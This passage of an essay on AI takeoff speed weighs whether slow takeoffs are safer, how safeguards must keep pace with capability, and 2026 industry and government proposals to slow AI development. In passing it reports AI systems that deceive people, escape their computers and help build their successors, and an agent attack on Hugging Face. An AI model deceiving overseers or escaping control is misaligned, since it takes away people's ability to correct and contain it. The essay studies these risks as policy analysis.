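| 2 points | 50% |

Early work in the slow case would be worth more than 0.1 points if some decisions were hard to reverse. Forethought lists several such decisions that people might have to make, including how to prevent whoever controls a superintelligence from seizing power. Gradual disempowerment could also make early work more valuable. If people lose the means to resist before they agree that there is a problem, later work can't replace early work, however slow the takeoff. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so even a little early research might be valuable.

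Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that a takeoff would last less than a year. At that probability, the fast case should get priority only if early work in the slow case is worth less than about two thirds of a point. Someone could therefore accept his forecast and still reasonably choose either project.

The 2 points are uncertain too. Early work on a fast takeoff would achieve almost nothing if disaster were inevitable, and less if many people were already doing it. If the next project would reduce the risk by only 0.5 points, and the slow-takeoff project would still reduce it by 0.1, the threshold rises to about 17%. One commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that three years with AI near human level would make a takeover about three times less likely. The commenter then asked whether people should try to improve the odds within those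 three years or put their effort elsewhere. An extra researcher may still make the most difference in a slow takeoff, even if it is safer.

The foundation could also fund a project that might help at either speed, such as developing better ways to detect deception. Suppose this project would reduce the risk by 1.5 points in the fast case and 0.08 in the slow one. With the original figures for the other projects, it would be the best choice if the probability of a fast takeoff were between about 1% and 14%.

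In 2017, Hanson advised waiting, and he could reasonably say that people knew too little about future AI to prepare for it. In 2026, researchers can study systems that deceive people, escape from their computers and help to build their successors. Hanson wanted people to wait until such systems existed, so his advice now supports doing much of the work that would have been too early in 2017.

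## Would a slower course be safer?

A foundation choosing between research projects can't change the speed of a takeoff, but governments and the largest AI companies may be able to, so it matters to them whether slower is safer. A slow takeoff has dangers of its own, and some of its benefits appear only if people use the time well. Critics of the fast-takeoff idea still tend to treat it as obvious that slower is safer, and many people who fear AI agree.

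### What people could do with more time

In a slow takeoff, each new AI system resembles the one before, so engineers are more likely to have seen its faults already. But a slow takeoff has more steps, and every step carries some risk. Suppose a single huge leap in ability has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. If developers cover the same distance in 20 small steps, each with a 0.5% chance of disaster, the total risk is about 9.5%, almost the same. Small steps are much safer only if developers learn enough from each one to reduce the risk further. If they reduced it to 0.1% a step, the total would be about 2%.

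More time also lets small accidents change people's minds. A company that ignores a theoretical argument may listen once an AI has done real damage. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the attack on Hugging Face, along with AI's growing part in building its own successors, convinced him companies must slow down. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

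Governments seem harder to move, even when warnings reach voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from the American midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though some may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Yet some incoming committee leaders in the House of Representatives were reportedly lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over some of their work.

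AI could do some of the safety research, and it could do more if more time passed between the first AI useful for this work and the first one that could take over. People would still need some way to check the results.

If it takes years to reach a dangerous level of capability, outsiders are more likely to notice which project is getting close and to intervene. Rivals also have time to keep up, so the leader is less likely to gain control of everyone else. How much safety this adds depends on who the outsiders and rivals are.

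### The dangers of going slowly

Keeping rivals level means that more of them reach superintelligence. Suppose a single company that reached it alone would have a 10% chance of losing control of its system. If 20 projects reached it instead, each with a 1% chance, the probability that at least one lost control would be about 18%. The other systems might be able to contain the one that went wrong, but they wouldn't necessarily prevent people from building it, because an AI that respected human independence might let people go on experimenting.

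Dangerous abilities would also have time to spread. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A two-month takeoff might end before anyone caught up, but a five-year one would leave plenty of time for copying, theft and publication. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos presented Ergo, a large new model that anyone can download and modify. Ergo may be harmless, but nobody will be able to recall the copies people have downloaded.

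A gradual process may also never give anyone an obvious reason to stop and check for danger. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, scientists reviewed whether it could destroy the Earth. Both groups had a definite event to assess in advance. A slow takeoff might consist of hundreds of new models, each a little better than the last, and nobody would know which one deserved such a review. A project likely to cause a fast takeoff might get more scrutiny if people could identify it beforehand. These two examples don't show that scrutiny would stop it, though, because both reviews were reassuring.

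Belief in gradual progress can also make people less careful. A company might be about to release a model ten times as capable as its last one when outsiders warn that the new model may be hiding its aims. The managers might answer that progress is gradual, that no weaker model has caused a catastrophe, and that any serious fault would have shown up in a milder form by now. They would probably be right about most releases, but they could give the same answer before one that went wrong.

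Even when warnings come, people may learn the wrong lesson from them. A company could stop one kind of misbehaviour without finding its cause, or decide that a model failed because it wasn't clever enough and build a cleverer one. People also get used to incidents, so after ten years of alarming reports and no catastrophe, the next report may attract little attention. People could instead come to see AI as they see nuclear power, which nearly everyone expects to need strict precautions, but that might take an accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

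A long transition would also give other problems time to develop. If AI put many people out of work years before it reached its most dangerous level, governments might face unrest just when they needed to regulate AI well. Gradual disempowerment is also mainly a danger of slow takeoffs.

On balance, a slow takeoff still looks safer. Several of its dangers come from people wasting the extra time, and a fast takeoff wouldn't give them that time at all. Managers can learn to be less complacent, but even careful ones can't finish a three-month investigation in a week. The extra competitors in a slow takeoff are a more serious objection, because using the time better doesn't remove them. They matter most to someone who trusts the leading project much more than its rivals.

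### If the first system is built correctly

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that if designers get an AI system's goals right, a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days would be less disruptive than one lasting months or years. He says that the phrase "intelligence explosion" misleads people into imagining huge, disruptive changes in the world. Takeoff speed describes how quickly the AI systems become more intelligent, not how quickly the rest of the world changes. A much more intelligent system would act with more information, insight and skill, so with the right goals it could manage the transition more gently than a series of less capable systems.

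A clumsy AI that puts people out of work could do more harm than a brilliant one that works out how to prevent the hardship. But this argument for a fast takeoff depends on the first systems having the right goals and keeping them as they improve. Sarma states this condition and acknowledges that a slower takeoff may give people a chance to intervene if the first systems have design flaws.

How sure would people need to be? Suppose a catastrophe counts as 1,000 units of harm, and the disruption of a slow takeoff counts as 10. In a fast takeoff, a flawed first system always causes a catastrophe and a correct one does no harm. In a slow takeoff, people suffer the disruption either way, but they correct half of the flawed systems in time. If *q* is the chance that the first system is correct, the fast takeoff does less expected harm when

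1,000(1 − *q*) < 10 + 500(1 − *q*)

This requires *q* to be above 98%. If the disruption counted as 100 units instead of 10, the threshold would be 80%. If it counted as 10 but people could correct only one flawed system in ten, the threshold would be 90%. The case for speed gets stronger as correction gets less reliable, but it would still require far more confidence in the first design than most researchers have. The example also assumes the same *q* for both takeoffs, although designers in a fast takeoff would have had less practice.

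It isn't clear that a system could have the right goals so early. Sarma explains value alignment, or building AI that acts according to human values, through three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The machine's only purpose should be to realize human values, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them by observing people's choices. A system that became superintelligent overnight could read every record of past choices, but it would have little time to see how people reacted to its own plans.

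Sarma also points out that good goals aren't enough when resources are short. If two people each want an apple and there is only one, wisdom can't satisfy both. A newly superintelligent system would start with only the factories and farmland that already existed, so it might have to disappoint some people for years, however well it understood them.

### Safeguards have to keep up

Whether a slow takeoff is safe also depends on how quickly safeguards improve. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can control as

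*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

Here *C*_AI is the AI systems' ability to cause important effects, and *C*_control is the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to assess, monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. If *C*_AI grows faster than *C*_control, the gap widens even without a sudden jump in either, so smooth progress can leave people in a worse position every year.

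The formula also shows why slowing everything down may not help. Suppose capability and safeguards had a common scale, on which capability is now 50 and safeguards are 62. The safeguards are adequate until capability overtakes them.

| | Capability gains per year | Safeguards gain per year | Capability overtakes safeguards | Level at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10 | 6 | after 3 years | 80 |
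| Both at half speed | 5 | 3 | after 6 years | 80 |
| Capability slows more | 5 | 4 | after 12 years | 110 |
| Only capability slows | 5 | 6 | never | – |

If AI capability and safeguards both advance at half speed, people get three more years, but they lose control of AI at the same level of ability. To make AI safer at that level, they have to slow capability more than safeguards.

Slower AI development would give legislatures more time to respond, because they take about as long to pass a law whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in about four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If that had taken eight years, legislators would have had twice as long to act. But research on how to make AI safe might slow down along with AI development, because it often needs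 the most capable models, as subjects or as assistants.

A company can change the balance between capability and safety work by reassigning staff. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to work such as safety and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If they are useful in their new jobs, capability development slows while safeguards improve.

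Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a widening gap doesn't show that people have lost control, or that they will. In the table's first row, the gap widens from the first day, but the safeguards remain adequate for three years. A company might release new models faster than it can write new safeguards and still be safe, because the existing restrictions cover the new models or because it can postpone using them. Conversely, a gap that stays the same, or even narrows, may already be dangerous.

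The table assumes a common scale that nobody has. A single score could also hide a serious weakness, since excellent protection against biological weapons would not make up for poor protection against cyberattacks. The sensible way to use the idea is to ask whether the safeguards against each kind of harm are improving quickly enough. Sienicki and Sienicki add that AI that speeds up research could also improve safeguards, so it would not necessarily widen the gap.

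### A slow takeoff is different from a late one

In 2023, Sam Altman argued for reaching human-level AI soon and then having a slow takeoff. Two hypothetical timelines show the appeal. In the first, human-level AI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2038. In the second, human-level AI arrives in January 2040 and superintelligence that December. The second timeline delays superintelligence by two years, but people would have less than a year with human-level systems instead of ten.

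Amodei thinks it made little sense to pause AI in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree. Studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later models. Models in 2026 have faults worth studying. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

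That is a good argument about research, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to start on regulation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's complaint that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly." Legislators who had started three years earlier could have set up and staffed an inspectorate without knowing exactly how the models would misbehave.

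Altman also hoped that an early start would keep a compute overhang from building up. Suppose a law forbids larger training runs for two years, but companies go on tripling their computing power every year. When the ban ends, a company can do a run nine times as large as its last. If researchers also triple the efficiency of their methods every year by working on small models, the new run is effectively 81 times as large. The company could then make several steps' worth of progress at once.

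Paul Christiano's reasons for expecting gradual progress don't apply very well to a ban on large training runs. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Yudkowsky cited human evolution as a sudden jump, since a fairly small change from an ape's brain gave people mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting apes for their ability to invent technology, so it had left easy improvements unused. The essay compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before remembering to hire a sales department. AI companies want useful products, and if a simple change would make one ten times better, they will make it. A ban would force them to leave known improvements unused too.

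Governments could avoid the leap by also limiting chip purchases, or by lifting the ban in stages. An overhang is therefore a much stronger reason to plan the end of a pause than to start early.

Events since 2023 have also weakened the argument for an early start. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's production of chips, which would have greatly increased the computing power available for a takeoff. Even if AI companies have few idle computers, they could still have an overhang, because a company whose AI became able to do research could move computers from serving customers to running AI researchers. AI has helped to build its successors despite the early start, and Altman now favours rules to slow that process.

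Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out those rules in a statement on 30 November 2026. According to Phillips, they called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. This fits the relative-rate argument better than a fixed delay would, because further progress would depend on the safeguards themselves. It would work only if somebody could tell whether the safeguards were sufficient.

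### AI developers ask for more time

Many people who are frightened of AI already hope for slow development, as the critics tell them to. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says there is a real risk that AI abilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The published page lists 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei signed soon afterwards, and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reported 1,293 signatories.

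The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early for one, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many signers wanted to slow down right away. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the measures would work only internationally and that carrying them out badly could make things worse.

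The companies say they can't slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after the puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies each score 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever its rival does, each company gains a point by racing, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. They could avoid this if each could check what the other was doing and slowed down only if the other did, or if a government punished racing by more than a point.

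In September, Amodei proposed three steps that would make this easier. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

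Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. Keeping them private would do very little to slow a takeoff, and might even make one look faster from outside, because the best systems would be further ahead of anything the public had seen. It also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

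President Trump rejected the slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins." The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. It is hard to satisfy both objections, since an agreement that kept America ahead would confirm the Chinese suspicion, and one that let China catch up would confirm Trump's fear. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his next essay.

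### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for American law. They include mandatory risk assessments, independent tests and a limit on how quickly AI can help build its successors. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety work.

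Toby Ord found that the most extreme kind of fast takeoff requires the time between AI generations to shrink towards zero. A compulsory wait between generations would prevent that. The table shows how many generations could fit in a year, and how much AI could improve in that time if each was twice as good as the last.

| Compulsory wait | If research and training took no time | Improvement in a year | If they took three months |
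|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 generations | about 67 million times | 3.5 generations |
| 60 days | 6 generations | 64 times | 2.4 generations |
| 90 days | 4 generations | 16 times | 2 generations |

At roughly the present pace, Anthropic's 14-day wait would reduce the number of model generations a year from four to three and a half. The wait would matter much more if AI made research very fast, but it would still allow an enormous improvement. The longer waits would be far more effective, unless companies responded by making larger improvements with each generation or by improving a model without training a new one.

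Anthropic has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay, and that the company wants to improve the model's security and alignment first. Smaller research projects are continuing, and UA.News reports that he expects them to make up for only some of the lost time. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, their product would grow by about 29% in six weeks, a small overhang compared with the 81-fold one from a two-year ban.

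The delay shows how a company that waits alone can let its competitors catch up or get further ahead. According to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four new models in its Gemini 4 series since the middle of October. Those releases are compatible with Hassabis's support for agreed limits.

One opponent of the plan, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Freedom Bunker's readers that it depends too much on the regulator, since Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who could stop it. Le Pogam also thinks that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such protection, having raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public less than two weeks before the essay appeared. But it is also delaying its own product, which is expensive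 and suggests that it is sincere.

Others think the plan is too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approves of most of it but worries that companies could satisfy the rules only on paper. He says the outside evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would know when to stop. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because an authoritarian state might get ahead. The blogger asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included every country, a question Amodei doesn't answer in his essay.

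Some American politicians want to go further and prevent a takeoff altogether, whether slow or fast. On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

### Will a slow takeoff happen by itself?

Pimentel, Altman and Amodei would probably all prefer a slow takeoff to a fast one, but they disagree about whether anyone has to act to bring it about.

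Gradualists expect a slow takeoff by default. Christiano argues that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it, so people will see the effects of the first kind before they have to deal with the second. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky replies that past rates of progress depended on human researchers. Minds that thought a million times as fast would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, and he sees no reason why their next computer chip should take as many months as ours. Factories would still limit them, but even with a much smaller speed-up, AI could advance faster than a legislature could respond.

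The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* take neither side. They say it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress, and they want people to have a way to slow it if necessary. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, because a speed limit slows development most when development is fastest, which is when people most need the limit. If a company produces a new generation of AI every two years, a compulsory 60-day wait makes each one take about 8% longer. If it produced one every month, the same wait would make each take three times as long.

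A gradualist who is confident in his forecast therefore has little reason to fear the delay itself. He might still object to the new powers it would give officials, or to the companies it might protect. Any delay that did take effect would put off useful discoveries. Amodei mentions at the start of the essay in which he asks the industry to slow down that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.
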